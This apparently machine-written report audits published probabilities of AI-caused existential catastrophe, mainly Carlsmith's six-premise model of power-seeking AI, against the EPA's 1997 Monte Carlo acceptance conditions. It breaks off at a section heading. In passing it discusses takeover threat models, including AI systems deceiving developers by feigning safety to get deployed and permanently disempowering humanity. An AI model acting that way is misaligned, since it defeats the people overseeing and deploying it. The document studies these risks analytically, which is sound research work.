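# Auditing AI catastrophe probability estimates against the EPA's Monte Carlo standards

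## The EPA's requirements, restated as questions for an AI risk estimate

Some researchers and forecasters have published estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, an event such as human extinction that destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential. No such catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody can check these estimates against past cases. To judge how far to trust an estimate, readers have to look at how it was produced and how much of the working was disclosed.

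Environmental regulators have long faced a milder version of this difficulty. An assessor who estimates how much of a pollutant children near a waste site will swallow also has little data and an incomplete model. In 1997 the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published eight numbered requirements, the Conditions for Acceptance, for any probabilistic risk assessment submitted to it. The agency wrote them for pollutants, but they also make a usable checklist for AI estimates. Their age is an advantage because nobody tailored them to favour a high or low figure.

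The first estimate to audit is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplied six conditional probabilities to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Other authors have built simulations on this six-premise model. The remaining estimates are aggregates, such as the median or mean of many people's forecasts. They come from forecasting tournaments and surveys of experts. Some of the forecasters are superforecasters, whom organisers selected for unusually accurate forecasts in earlier short-range tournaments.

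### A Monte Carlo analysis with two inputs

In a Monte Carlo analysis a computer calculates a model many times, each time with inputs that it draws at random from stated distributions. The answer is then a distribution as well, instead of one figure. Poulter (1998), in *Monte Carlo Simulation in Environmental Risk Assessment*, illustrates the method with children who swallow contaminated soil. A child's daily intake of the contaminant is the product of two inputs: the concentration in the soil and the amount of soil the child swallows. Suppose, with figures invented for the purpose, that the inputs take these values:

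| Chance | Contaminant in the soil (mg per kg) | Soil swallowed (mg per day) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 50 |
| 40% | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 200 | 400 |

The computer picks a concentration according to the chances in the first column, picks an amount of soil in the same way, multiplies the two and stores the product. After many thousands of rounds, the distribution of the products stabilizes. The median is 2.5 micrograms a day, the mean is about 4.7, and the 95th percentile (the lowest value that at least 95% of draws do not exceed) is 20.

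A cautious assessor without a simulation might take the highest value of each input and report 80 micrograms. That figure occurs in only one draw in a hundred and is four times the 95th percentile. The gap widens as inputs are added. Poulter cites a real case in which New Jersey's environmental agency used upper-bound values for three exposure factors and estimated the risk from chloroform in soil at 8.3 in a million, while the 95th percentile of a Monte Carlo simulation was 0.95 in a million.

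Two inputs with three values each give only nine products, so anyone can work out the whole distribution on paper. Real assessments have too many inputs for that. An assessment of skin contact with contaminated soil, which Poulter describes as simplified, had 17 parameters, 12 of them with distributions.

The example also makes the unstated assumption that the two inputs are independent, as the simplest simulations do. If the children who swallow the most soil also play on the dirtiest ground, high values of the two inputs occur together, and so do low values. In the extreme case, where the pairing is perfect, the mean rises from 4.7 to about 10 micrograms and the 95th percentile from 20 to 80, although neither input's distribution has changed. Two inputs have a dependence when learning the value of one should change what one believes about the other.

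The chances in the first column could be frequencies, as when half of the soil samples measured 10 milligrams. They could also be subjective probabilities, which express how strongly a person believes something, given what that person knows. EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) allows both readings and bases the choice on the available data and on how much subjectivity the analyst thinks appropriate. The agency adds that directly representative and complete data are rare in exposure work, and that inferences without them are "inherently subjective". Every published probability of AI catastrophe is subjective, and an auditor who follows the EPA cannot reject one merely because it rests on belief.

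The EPA does insist on another distinction, between variability and uncertainty. Variability is real difference between members of a population. Some children swallow more soil than others, for example, and further study will describe that spread better without removing it. Uncertainty is lack of knowledge about a quantity, a model or a scenario, and further study may reduce it. An assessor who has tested the soil in only ten places is uncertain about the average concentration, and can test more places to estimate it better. An analyst can keep variability and uncertainty separate by running one simulation inside another. The outer loop draws a guess at the uncertain facts, the inner loop simulates the varied children using that guess, and the process repeats. The analyst can then make statements with two percentages, such as being 95 percent confident that 90 percent of children fall below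 a given intake.

The spread in an estimate of AI catastrophe is almost entirely uncertainty, because nothing in the estimate corresponds to the children. There is only one world, and by a given date the catastrophe either has happened in it or hasn't. Forecasters differ, sometimes enormously, but they differ in their opinions about that single outcome.

### Who wrote the two texts, and what they cover

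By the mid-1990s, desktop computers had made simulation easy. Poulter reports that regulated companies welcomed at least some uses of it, partly because it could show how much caution had built up in the EPA's usual calculations. The EPA's reasons were broader. Several official documents, including a 1994 National Academy of Sciences report, had called for a better account of variability and uncertainty, and the agency had concluded from experience that analysts benefited from simulation only if they followed certain standards of practice.

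The Risk Assessment Forum, which builds scientific consensus on risk methods within the EPA, held a workshop in May 1996 with practitioners from inside and outside the agency. A technical panel under Michael Firestone used the workshop's recommendations to write sixteen numbered principles, which the agency published in March 1997. On May 15 of that year, Deputy Administrator Fred Hansen signed EPA's *Policy for Use of Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessment* (1997), which contains the eight Conditions and attaches the sixteen principles to explain them more fully.

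Under the policy, the EPA treats an assessment that uses Monte Carlo analysis like any other, provided it satisfies the Conditions. The agency recommended a tiered approach, in which analysts begin with a simple calculation and add complexity only where the decision requires it. It also wrote that the spirit of the policy and the Conditions apply equally to other methods of analysing variability and uncertainty, so it is reasonable to apply the Conditions to a survey median, even though it involves no simulation.

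By its own terms, the policy creates no legal rights or obligations, the EPA keeps its discretion over how to conduct any given assessment, and a departure from the text is not a legitimate basis for delaying an EPA decision. The items on the list are requirements only in the sense that the EPA expects to find them in assessments it reviews, so an AI researcher who never submitted anything to the agency has broken no rule by leaving one out.

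The EPA also left a large part of human health risk assessment out of the policy. These assessments have an exposure side (how much of the substance reaches people) and a dose-response side (how the probability or severity of harm rises with the amount). The EPA applied the Conditions only to the exposure side, excluding dose-response until it had studied the use of probabilistic methods there. For ecological assessments, it included both. In October 2024, participants in a two-day workshop were still discussing how such methods might eventually be used in human health assessments, according to the EPA's *Advancing Quantitative Analysis in Human Health Assessments through Probabilistic Methods* (2024).

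The exclusion weakens the analogy with AI, and an auditor should acknowledge this. An estimate of AI catastrophe also has two parts, the likelihood that dangerous systems come into use and the amount of harm that follows if they do. The second part resembles dose-response, and in 1997 the EPA was not ready to apply its standard to dose-response in humans. An AI estimate that satisfied all eight Conditions would therefore still apply the standard more widely than the agency was then prepared to.

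Before the Conditions, the EPA states a proviso. It accepts probabilistic techniques as viable tools "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions", which authors must have before they begin. Most of the Conditions concern what authors must report, and an author can carefully document every input without adequate support for any of them. An estimate that does well on the Conditions may therefore still fail the proviso.

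### Whether the texts still stand in 2026

Both documents are almost thirty years old, and the EPA has since reorganised its science. As of May 2026, however, the EPA still offered the 1997 policy for download, on a page last updated in August 2025 with no notice of withdrawal. On its page for the *Report of the Workshop on Selecting Input Distributions for Probabilistic Assessments*, updated in January 2026, the agency describes the policy in the present tense as its position. The page for the *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* was also still online in October 2025. There the agency describes the principles as a minimum set that should not hinder scientifically defensible improvements.

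The newer layer is Gold Standard Science, a programme that began with Executive Order 14303 of May 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). The order lists nine tenets for federal science. Several restate what the EPA already wanted in 1997, such as reproducibility, transparency and the communication of error and uncertainty. The tenets on falsifiable hypotheses, unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest have no counterpart among the eight Conditions.

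The order's rules on using scientific data are more relevant to an audit. Agencies must, so far as practicable, publish the models behind influential scientific information, including any source code. Staff must document how uncertainty propagates through a model and be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are. They should rely on highly unlikely or overly precautionary scenarios only where these are required by law or otherwise pertinent to the agency's action. An agency head may decide how far the order applies to national security work, and a federal estimate of AI catastrophe could plausibly fall under that exception.

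The EPA has described its compliance in two reports, both titled *EPA's Implementation of Gold Standard Science*. In the first, published in January 2026, the agency lists sensitivity analysis, scenario analysis and numerical statements of uncertainty among its methods. It also says it strives to provide data, code and models so that the public can reproduce results and test other assumptions. The agency adopts a White House definition under which a finding is reproducible when independent researchers reach it through several different methods. This is stricter than its 1997 test, which called only for enough information for someone else to duplicate the calculation. The 1997 test is a fairer starting point for AI estimates because it assesses the document rather than agreement across the field.

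The second report, EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (September 2026), covers the six months to the end of January 2026, when the agency was still working on metrics for the programme and a general training course. An April memorandum by the Deputy Administrator, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026), deals more directly with risk assessment. In it, Fotouhi told the EPA's programme offices to make their own hazard and dose-response judgments, for which they had often drawn on a central database, the Integrated Risk Information System. He argued for this change partly because the system's assessors had stacked one conservative assumption on another, the same problem as in the example of the two worst-case soil values. He cited critics who found that the system's value for the sterilising gas ethylene oxide was at least 10,000 times below the level that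 occurs naturally in the human body.

Neither the memorandum nor the September report mentions the 1997 policy, so neither repeals it, but we can infer little from this about how often EPA staff still consult it. It is reasonable to conclude that the policy and the principles stand as published guidance, and that Gold Standard Science adds requirements on code, peer review and conflicts of interest, which bind federal agencies but not independent authors.

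### Earlier attempts to grade existential risk estimates

Scholars of existential risk have graded such figures before, using other criteria. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and sorted them by method. They then rated each method on a four-point scale, from Very Low to High, for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups and usefulness to decision-makers. They built on an earlier evaluation by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel.

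The doomsday argument, a statistical argument, is an example of how the ratings work. It infers humanity's prospects from our position in the sequence of all humans who will ever live, or in the span of human history. It rates high on accessibility because it needs no data on any particular hazard, but Very Low on every other criterion. Estimates based on it range from a chance below 2.5 percent that humanity does not survive another 5,100 years to a 20 percent chance that it does not survive the next century.

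Their survey also includes estimates that closely resemble the six-premise model. Each treats an unprecedented event as the last link in a chain and multiplies the conditional probabilities along the way. Three of these estimates concern the risk that research on enhanced influenza viruses would set off a pandemic: one by Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester, one by Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, and one by Ron Fouchier. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the same simple model as Fouchier, yet the two answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Martin Hellman multiplied the probabilities of four successive events to estimate the chance of nuclear war arising from a crisis like the one over Cuba, and he openly chose his evidence so as not to seem alarmist. Readers learn very little from the formula alone about why an answer came out as it did, so they also need to see the inputs and the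 reasons for them.

Beard and colleagues found no single best method. They were more critical that the field kept citing figures from poor applications of a method when more robust applications existed.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) replied in the same year. In his own summary, GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, he notes that the methods rated well on rigour, uncertainty and utility are rated badly on accessibility. Because good numbers are hard to produce, Baum argues that one should first ask whether a number is needed. If an action reduces a risk and has no downside, it is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. The EPA's tiered approach follows similar logic, since the agency sees no need for a simulation when a simple calculation shows that exposure is clearly below the level of concern. In their reply, *Existential Risk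 Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept the trade-off but argue that the field could easily improve rigour and accessibility together.

These ratings apply to methods, so someone who uses a respectable method but publishes only a bare number still gets credit for the method. This report uses the EPA's Conditions because they apply to individual documents. No published work appears to have graded an AI risk estimate against the EPA's text, so the questions and grades that follow are new. Neither the agency nor any of the scholars just named has endorsed them.

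### The eight Conditions as questions

The table summarizes each Condition, gives the numbers of the principles the EPA lists behind it, and restates it as a question about an estimate of AI catastrophe. The EPA uses "endpoint" to mean the outcome whose probability or size an assessment estimates. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when an input, an assumption or the structure of the model changes.

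| Condition | What the EPA asks of the authors | Principles | Question for an AI estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State the purpose, scope and questions; define the endpoints well; discuss highly exposed or susceptible groups | none listed | Which outcome, by what date, from which kind of AI, and on what assumptions about human countermeasures? |
| 2 | Document all methods, models, data, software and important assumptions; discuss how representative the data are; give enough detail for independent reproduction | 4, 5, 6, 11 | Could a stranger recompute the figure from the published material, and see what evidence stands behind each input? |
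| 3 | Present and discuss sensitivity analyses; apply probabilistic methods to the factors that matter | 1, 2 | Which premise, assumption or group of forecasters moves the result most, and by how much? |
| 4 | Discuss moderate to strong dependencies between inputs, account for them, and show their effect on the output | 1, 14 | If one input proves too high, are the others probably too high as well, and does the calculation allow for that? |
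| 5 | Show every input and output distribution in tables and graphs; justify the choice of distributions; separate variability from uncertainty where possible | 3, 7, 8, 10, 12, 13 | Can a reader see the full spread of inputs and results, and the reason for each distribution's shape? |
| 6 | Present and discuss the numerical stability of the centre and the upper tail of the output | 9 | Do the average and the extreme results hold still when the simulation runs again with more draws? |
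| 7 | Report single-value calculations too, if possible, and explain differences from the probabilistic result | 15 | Is there a plain calculation beside the simulation, with an account of any gap between them? |
| 8 | Align the exposure estimates with the toxicity measure | none listed | Do the estimates under comparison share an endpoint and a date? |

Most of these carry over without much strain. Conditions 1 and 8 need more explanation.

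Condition 1 calls for a full discussion of any highly exposed or susceptible groups that the assessment evaluates, such as children or the elderly. Extinction spares no group, so this clause does not apply to an extinction estimate. Scope still matters, and in one respect it matters more than it does for soil, because a high estimate of AI risk may lead people to take precautions that lower the risk, whereas a soil contaminant does not react to an assessment. Beard and colleagues deal with this by generally assuming that people go on reducing risk about as much as they did when the assessment was made. An author who assumes something else can reach a different number without disagreeing about AI. The question beside Condition 1 is therefore about how much the estimate assumes people will do to reduce the risk.

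It is not immediately obvious how Condition 8 applies to AI. A toxicity measure often has fixed assumptions built in, such as a body weight or a length of exposure. The EPA requires assessors to correct any mismatch between these assumptions and the exposure estimate before multiplying the two. For example, suppose a cancer risk factor assumes a lifetime of exposure, and an assessor multiplies it by the daily intake of a child who lived near the site for two years. The product is wrong even if the assessor derived both numbers carefully.

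For AI estimates, the equivalent mistake is to compare figures that answer different questions. Baum describes the probability of existential catastrophe as the probability that some event exceeds a minimum severity. Beard and colleagues set that minimum at the collapse of civilisation, while others set it at extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, notes that global catastrophic risk has no single crisp definition and that only some global catastrophes would end in extinction. Beard, Rowe and Fox reply to Baum that a term like "existential catastrophe" can be normative as well as descriptive. Two forecasters who expect the same future may therefore disagree on whether it counts as one.

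A little notation shows when a comparison is legitimate. Write p(s, t) for the probability that an event of at least severity s occurs by year t. For any one consistent forecaster, p cannot rise as the severity threshold goes up, and it cannot fall as the date moves later. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so

p(extinction, 2070) ≤ p(existential catastrophe, 2070) ≤ p(existential catastrophe, 2100).

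Either existential catastrophe by 2070 or extinction by 2100 could be more probable, because the first has a looser threshold and the second covers a longer period. If one source gives 5 percent for the first and another gives 1 percent for the second, the two may disagree by a factor of five, slightly, or not at all. Anyone who presents two such figures together should give the reader a way to convert between them or say that none exists.

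### Five grades and the test that separates them

An audit needs more than pass and fail, because the remedies differ. An author who ran a sensitivity analysis and left it out of the paper can repair the omission in an afternoon. Nobody can sample a population of planets on which AI took over. Each requirement therefore receives one of five grades:

- Met, if the published material contains what the EPA asks for.
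- Recoverable, if existing records, such as a spreadsheet or the individual forecasts behind a median, would meet the requirement once their owner published them.
- Needs new work, if nobody has done the necessary analysis or gathered the necessary data, but somebody could.
- Fails in principle, if no disclosure and no feasible study would be enough.
- Not applicable, if the estimate lacks the thing that the requirement governs. A single multiplication has no random draws, so its numerical stability is not in question.

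The hard boundary is between "needs new work" and failure in principle, and it depends on whether any feasible study or disclosure could satisfy the requirement. A study is feasible if people could carry it out without waiting for the catastrophe or for the date by which it was forecast to occur, even if the work would be expensive. If an assessor lacks soil samples from part of a site, for example, the grade is "needs new work" because someone can collect them, even at great expense. A requirement to compare a forecast of extinction with how often forecasts of that kind have come true fails in principle, because no such record exists and none can exist while people are alive to read it.

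One Condition can earn two grades. Condition 2 covers both publishing the formula and discussing how well the data represent the case at hand, and an author may do the first and neglect the second. The grade must also follow what the EPA actually asks, which is often less than it seems. For the data, Condition 2 requires only a discussion of how representative they are, so an author can meet that requirement by admitting that they represent the case poorly. The agency wants variability and uncertainty separated "where possible" in Condition 5 and single-value calculations "if possible" in Condition 7. In Principle 10, the agency concedes that no analyst can characterise every source of uncertainty and allows a description in words where numbers are unavailable.

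The eight Conditions allow so much latitude that an estimate of an unprecedented event can meet more of them than one might expect. The opening proviso is stricter because it calls for adequate data. An estimate can earn credit under Condition 2 for disclosing that its data are poor, but disclosure alone does not satisfy the proviso.

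## Checking the scope, documentation and reproducibility of Carlsmith's estimate

In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out the six-premise model and gave a probability for each premise. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and released it as a draft in April 2021. In May 2022 he added notes in which he raised his overall estimate.

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand the world well enough to see what they could do with more power over it. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. In plain words, the premises run as follows:

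| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65.0% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52.0% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
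| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than, say, $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, so the six can be multiplied:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0514

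Carlsmith reports this 5.14 percent as about 5 percent.

### What the estimate covers

Condition 1 requires a clear purpose, a stated scope and a well-defined endpoint. Carlsmith states his purpose in the introduction, where he writes that he mainly hopes to lay out the arguments so that people can debate them productively, and cares less about any specific number. He limits the scope to power-seeking that arises from problems with a system's own objectives, which excludes the use of obedient AI for bad ends.

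Carlsmith also explains that he chose 2070 because he and many readers, or their children, should live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. His arguments do not depend on that year, and he expects a later one would raise the probability. People alive in 2070 could check whether anyone had built APS systems and whether those systems had caused great damage. Premise 5 is harder to check, because nobody in 2070 could tell a permanent loss of power from one that ends in 2090.

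The trillion-dollar threshold in premise 4 is imprecise. Carlsmith introduces it with the word "say", and the premise doesn't specify the period over which to add up the damage or how to price deaths. He does give a sense of scale by noting that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion.

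This vagueness does less harm to the final figure than one might expect. Suppose that AI systems cannot disempower humanity without causing at least the threshold amount of damage. Then, given premises 1 to 3,

P(damage) × P(disempowerment, given damage) = P(disempowerment),

wherever the threshold lies. Carlsmith's two numbers give 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26. If he had set the threshold at ten trillion dollars and lowered premise 4 to 52 percent, he would have had to raise premise 5 to 50 percent to stay consistent, and the product would still be 0.26. The threshold does matter when two people compare their answers to premise 4 alone, since they may have different amounts or kinds of damage in mind.

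The definition of an APS system is similarly loose. Carlsmith concedes that his standard for advanced capability is imprecise and probably includes some systems too weak to threaten anyone. He lets readers substitute a stricter definition, but those who do should also change several of the probabilities, because systems that meet it would arrive later and be more dangerous.

Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate already takes human countermeasures into account. He expects a good number of smaller failures to serve as warnings before any trillion-dollar one, and he lists regulation, market pressure and self-interest among the reasons premise 4 might be false. Under premise 5, he allows that the world may respond effectively even at that late stage. However, he does not say how much safety work he assumes, and he sets aside the question of which measures would lower the risk. If a government doubled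 its spending on AI safety, a reader could not tell whether Carlsmith had already allowed for it.

Carlsmith says that his premises aren't precise enough for the kind of forecasts used in prediction markets. He invites others to write sharper versions, but warns that too much precision can exclude scenarios that ought to count. This answers Condition 1 candidly but leaves the definitions imprecise. Carlsmith thinks that the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 is less ambiguous than the steps towards it. He is probably right, since people who disagree about what counts as agentic planning could still agree on whether humans were in charge.

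### An endpoint that depends on a view of what is valuable

The first five premises concern events, and premise 6 is that those events would be an existential catastrophe. Whether they would be depends on what makes the future valuable. Carlsmith takes his definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, who deliberately leaves open how to measure humanity's long-term potential. Ord also counts any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to as part of humanity.

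On that definition, a world run by AI systems might not be a catastrophe. If the systems were moral agents and made something good of the future, one could argue that humanity's potential had survived in them. Carlsmith considers several grounds for such optimism, for example that the systems might be conscious and happy, or that intelligent agents might converge on similar objectives. He thinks the intrinsic rightness of those objectives is a bad reason to expect convergence, and he leaves the other possibilities largely unexplored. He adds that humans may eventually be right to share power with AI systems, provided they choose to do so knowingly.

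He also sees a problem with Ord's definition. Defining an existential catastrophe as a drastic fall in the expected value of the future would mean that bad news could count as one. For example, if astronomers discovered that the universe was much smaller than they had thought, the expected value of the future would drop although nothing had happened to anyone. Carlsmith, like Ord, leaves the problem unresolved.

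Suppose two readers accept the first five probabilities, and so agree on a 5.4 percent chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070. One follows Carlsmith and gives premise 6 a probability of 95 percent. The other thinks AI successors would probably do well and gives it 30 percent. The two readers expect exactly the same things to happen, but their estimates of existential catastrophe are 5.1 and 1.6 percent, which looks like a threefold disagreement about the danger of AI.

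The EPA's endpoints also involve values, since someone has to decide that a tumour or a damaged liver is worth preventing. Once the agency has made that choice, a pathologist can count tumours without making it again. Premise 6 puts the value judgement inside the calculation, where no observation will settle it. Carlsmith's 95 percent is more like a prediction about his own opinion. Riley Harris writes in a 2023 *Summary* of a shorter version of the report that Carlsmith believes further thought would lead him to regard unintended disempowerment as very likely equivalent to extinction.

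Because premise 6 is separate, anyone can stop at premise 5 and quote 5.4 percent for disempowerment, which requires no theory of value. Carlsmith's estimate with premise 6 included is only slightly lower, at 5.1 percent, but the gap would be large for anyone who doubts that premise. To define the full endpoint well, an author would have to say which futures count as having lost most of their value, and by what standard. Readers would then know what the number meant even if they rejected the standard.

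### The reasons given for each premise

Carlsmith's documentation is easy to find, as Condition 2 requires. His sections on timelines, incentives, alignment, deployment, correction and catastrophe correspond to the six premises in order, and a later section lists the probabilities with a short explanation of each. Some premises get much more support than others. In the draft's table of contents, alignment takes up about 23 pages, deployment and correction about ten each, and catastrophe two. The passage on how likely APS systems are by 2070 fills roughly one page.

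That page is the weakest point in the documentation. Carlsmith states that his 65 percent comes mainly from his own forecast of AI progress, which the report does not discuss. He does cite several sources that influenced him:

- A model by Ajeya Cotra, which starts from the computing power of the human brain, gives more than 65 percent for "transformative" AI by 2070.
- Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave 54 percent in April 2021 for parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040, and a median date of 2038 for the first artificial general intelligence.
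- Experts surveyed about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave medians of more than 30 or more than 50 percent by 2066, depending on the wording. When the survey asked about full automation of labour, the medians fell to 3 or 10 percent.

Carlsmith calls the expert answers inconsistent and advises against giving them much weight. He does not say how much weight he gave the other sources, or how he arrived at 65% from them all. None of the sources is about APS systems specifically. They cover AI that transforms the economy, AI that matches human intelligence and AI that can replace every worker, and an APS system could arrive before any of these. Condition 2 calls for a discussion of such mismatches. If these proxies are harder to achieve than premise 1, their figures suggest a higher probability for premise 1.

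The sources have also aged. Harris says premise 1 appears to be a judgement call. He reports that by September 2023 the Metaculus probability of parity before 2040 had risen above 90 percent, and the forecast for the first "weakly general" AI had moved from 2038 to 2027. Because Carlsmith did not publish his weights, readers cannot work out how far these changes should move his 65 percent.

Carlsmith argues both sides of premises 2 to 5 in some detail. For premise 2, he relies mainly on the usefulness of planning and strategic awareness for tasks that people want done. He gives less weight to the possibilities that current training methods favour systems with these traits, or that the traits emerge unplanned as systems grow more sophisticated. The remaining 20 percent reflects the chance that collections of specialised tools will do the work instead. He notes that people have often been wrong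 to argue that a machine needs an ability because humans use it for the same task.

Carlsmith finds premise 3 hard to judge. Designers train AI systems by selecting for good behaviour on some measure, and do not directly control or understand the objectives that result. He therefore expects full alignment to be very difficult. But a system only needs to behave well in the situations it will meet, and its makers can limit both its abilities and those situations. A dangerous system must also look attractive enough to deploy. It might do so by pretending to be safe, but Carlsmith considers such deception fairly specific behaviour that developers will be watching for. Without such deception, he expects ordinary testing to expose many of the problems.

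At premise 4, Carlsmith assumes that dangerous but tempting systems can be built. He weighs the variety of developers and his pessimism about international coordination, for which he cites climate change, against the warnings and incentives already mentioned. He gives premise 5 the same 40 percent as premise 3, but for different reasons. He reasons that a trillion dollars of damage is far short of the end of human control, but that a world that had already allowed that much damage would be poorly placed to stop things from getting worse. He says he has not thought very much about premise 6.

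Carlsmith therefore explains why he put each of these numbers neither near zero nor near one, but not why he chose its exact value. He does not start from a base rate and adjust it, and he gives no measurement that would imply 40 percent rather than 25 or 60. He supports these premises with arguments, analogies and examples from AI systems of the time, and he is unsure what some of the examples show. For instance, he could not tell whether the language model GPT-3 or the game-playing system AlphaStar really planned in the relevant sense.

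Carlsmith partly makes up for this with general warnings. He finds the whole picture a very specific way for things to go, and suspects that such visions usually turn out wrong. He says he has allowed only "hazily" for this and for the shared concerns of the people he talks to. Readers cannot tell which premises' probabilities he lowered as a result, or by how much.

### Recomputing the 5 percent

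Anyone with a calculator can reproduce the 5 percent, which is all Condition 2 requires for the result. In an appendix, Carlsmith also restates the argument with three premises instead of six, which allows a second check. He assigns 65 percent to the arrival of APS systems, 35 percent to the alignment problem and 20 percent to a catastrophe given the other two. The product is 4.55 percent, which he again rounds to about 5.

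The two versions of the estimate agree only after rounding. The shorter argument drops two conditions, the strong incentives and the trillion dollars of damage, so every scenario that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three. Its probability should therefore be at least the longer version's 5.14 percent, but its unrounded figure is lower. Raising the last input from 20 to 23 percent would remove the inconsistency. Carlsmith says that differences this small are lost in the noise, and the slip has no practical importance, but readers can find it because the inputs are published. The agreement between the versions adds little support for the 5 percent, because he had the six premises in mind when he chose the three numbers and tried to keep them consistent.

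Carlsmith would probably add a percentage point or two to his 5.14 percent estimate to account for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all the premises. He calls this adjustment especially unprincipled.

### The revision to more than 10 percent

In his May 2022 notes, Carlsmith writes that his estimate has risen to more than 10 percent. He leaves the six original probabilities unchanged, so the only full calculation readers have is for his earlier estimate.

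Carlsmith's old inputs rule out some explanations for the change. Even if he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible (premise 1) and that people would have strong incentives to build them (premise 2), the remaining four probabilities would multiply to 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0988, or 9.9 percent. To exceed 10 percent, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of alignment, damage, disempowerment or its moral significance. Many explanations still fit. Raising premise 3 alone from 40 to 78 percent would be enough, as would raising the probability of each of the first five premises by about a seventh.

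Even this inference depends on what the new figure covers. In the introduction, Carlsmith applies it to scenarios where all six premises hold. In the note beside the probabilities, he describes it as his overall estimate for power-seeking AI, which could include the extra point or two. If it does, certainty about the first two premises might be enough after all. "More than 10 percent" is also only a lower limit, so the figure could be 11 percent or 50 percent.

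*Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* announces a version of Carlsmith's report less than half as long as the original, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) published as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press). The conclusion quoted in the announcement again gives a figure of more than 10 percent, but as the chance that Carlsmith lives to see humanity permanently and involuntarily disempowered. This outcome stops at premise 5 and replaces the 2070 deadline with his lifetime. Harris's summary keeps 2070 and applies the figure to three events together. Neither the announcement nor the summary gives revised probabilities for the six premises, so the gap remains unless the chapter or another source provides them.

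Carlsmith also mentions that he tried a rough model in Guesstimate, an online spreadsheet tool that runs Monte Carlo simulations. The model drew values from high and low ranges for the premises. He names the software, as Condition 2 requires, but doesn't give the ranges, the shapes of the distributions or the number of draws. Nobody can reproduce the simulation without these details, but the 5 percent estimate doesn't depend on it.

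### Recomputing a result and reaching the same judgement

A second analyst can reproduce only the multiplication in Carlsmith's estimate. The inputs are subjective probabilities, and the report's arguments do not imply particular values for them, so a reader who finds no error in the report may still assign 20 percent where Carlsmith assigned 40. In an assessment of contaminated soil, a second analyst can often also fit a distribution to the laboratory measurements and check whether it matches the published one.

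Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate passes the EPA's reproducibility test, which covers only the calculation. Passing is not evidence that an independent person would arrive at 5 percent. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, came fairly close when he assigned probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's, but Carlsmith reports that his own central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he was thinking about.

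Better disclosure could narrow the gap. An author could state a starting figure for each premise, then list the considerations that raised or lowered it and roughly by how much. A reader who disagreed could then point to a particular step. The final judgement would still not be mechanical, but the EPA does not ask for that.

### Grades under Conditions 1 and 2

Several grades depend on which records Carlsmith kept. In the table, a record counts as existing only if he mentions having made it. The Guesstimate model therefore counts as recoverable, while revised premise probabilities count as new work. The second grade would change if he did write those probabilities down.

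| Item | Grade | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Condition 1** | | |
| Purpose, date and type of AI risk | Met | |
| Definitions inside the premises | Needs new work | A test for APS systems, and a rule for adding up damage |
| Assumed human countermeasures | Needs new work | A statement of how much safety effort the estimate takes for granted |
| Endpoint: permanent disempowerment | Met | |
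| Endpoint: existential catastrophe | Needs new work | A stated standard for which futures have lost most of their value |
| Highly exposed or susceptible groups | Not applicable | |
| **Condition 2** | | |
| Method and formula | Met | |
| Forecast behind premise 1 | Needs new work | The forecast itself, with the weight given to each source |
| Arguments for premises 2 to 5 | Met | |
| Step from those arguments to the numbers | Needs new work | A starting figure and the main adjustments for each premise |
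| Grounds for premise 6 | Needs new work | An argument about the value of futures that AI systems control |
| How well the data represent the case | Needs new work | A comparison of APS systems with the targets of the cited forecasts |
| Reproducing the 5 percent | Met | |
| Reproducing the figure of more than 10 percent | Needs new work | Six revised probabilities, and whether the figure includes other scenarios |
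| Reproducing the Guesstimate simulation | Recoverable | The saved model, or its ranges, distributions and number of draws |

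## Testing sensitivity and dependence in the six-premise model

Anyone can recompute Carlsmith's 5 percent, but he could reasonably have chosen other inputs. Under Condition 3, authors should show how far a result moves when its inputs change. Under Condition 4, they should address whether the inputs depend on one another and how that affects the result. Carlsmith published one sensitivity result and a few remarks on dependence. Because his six probabilities are public, outsiders can do most of the remaining analysis.

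### The range from 1 to 40 percent

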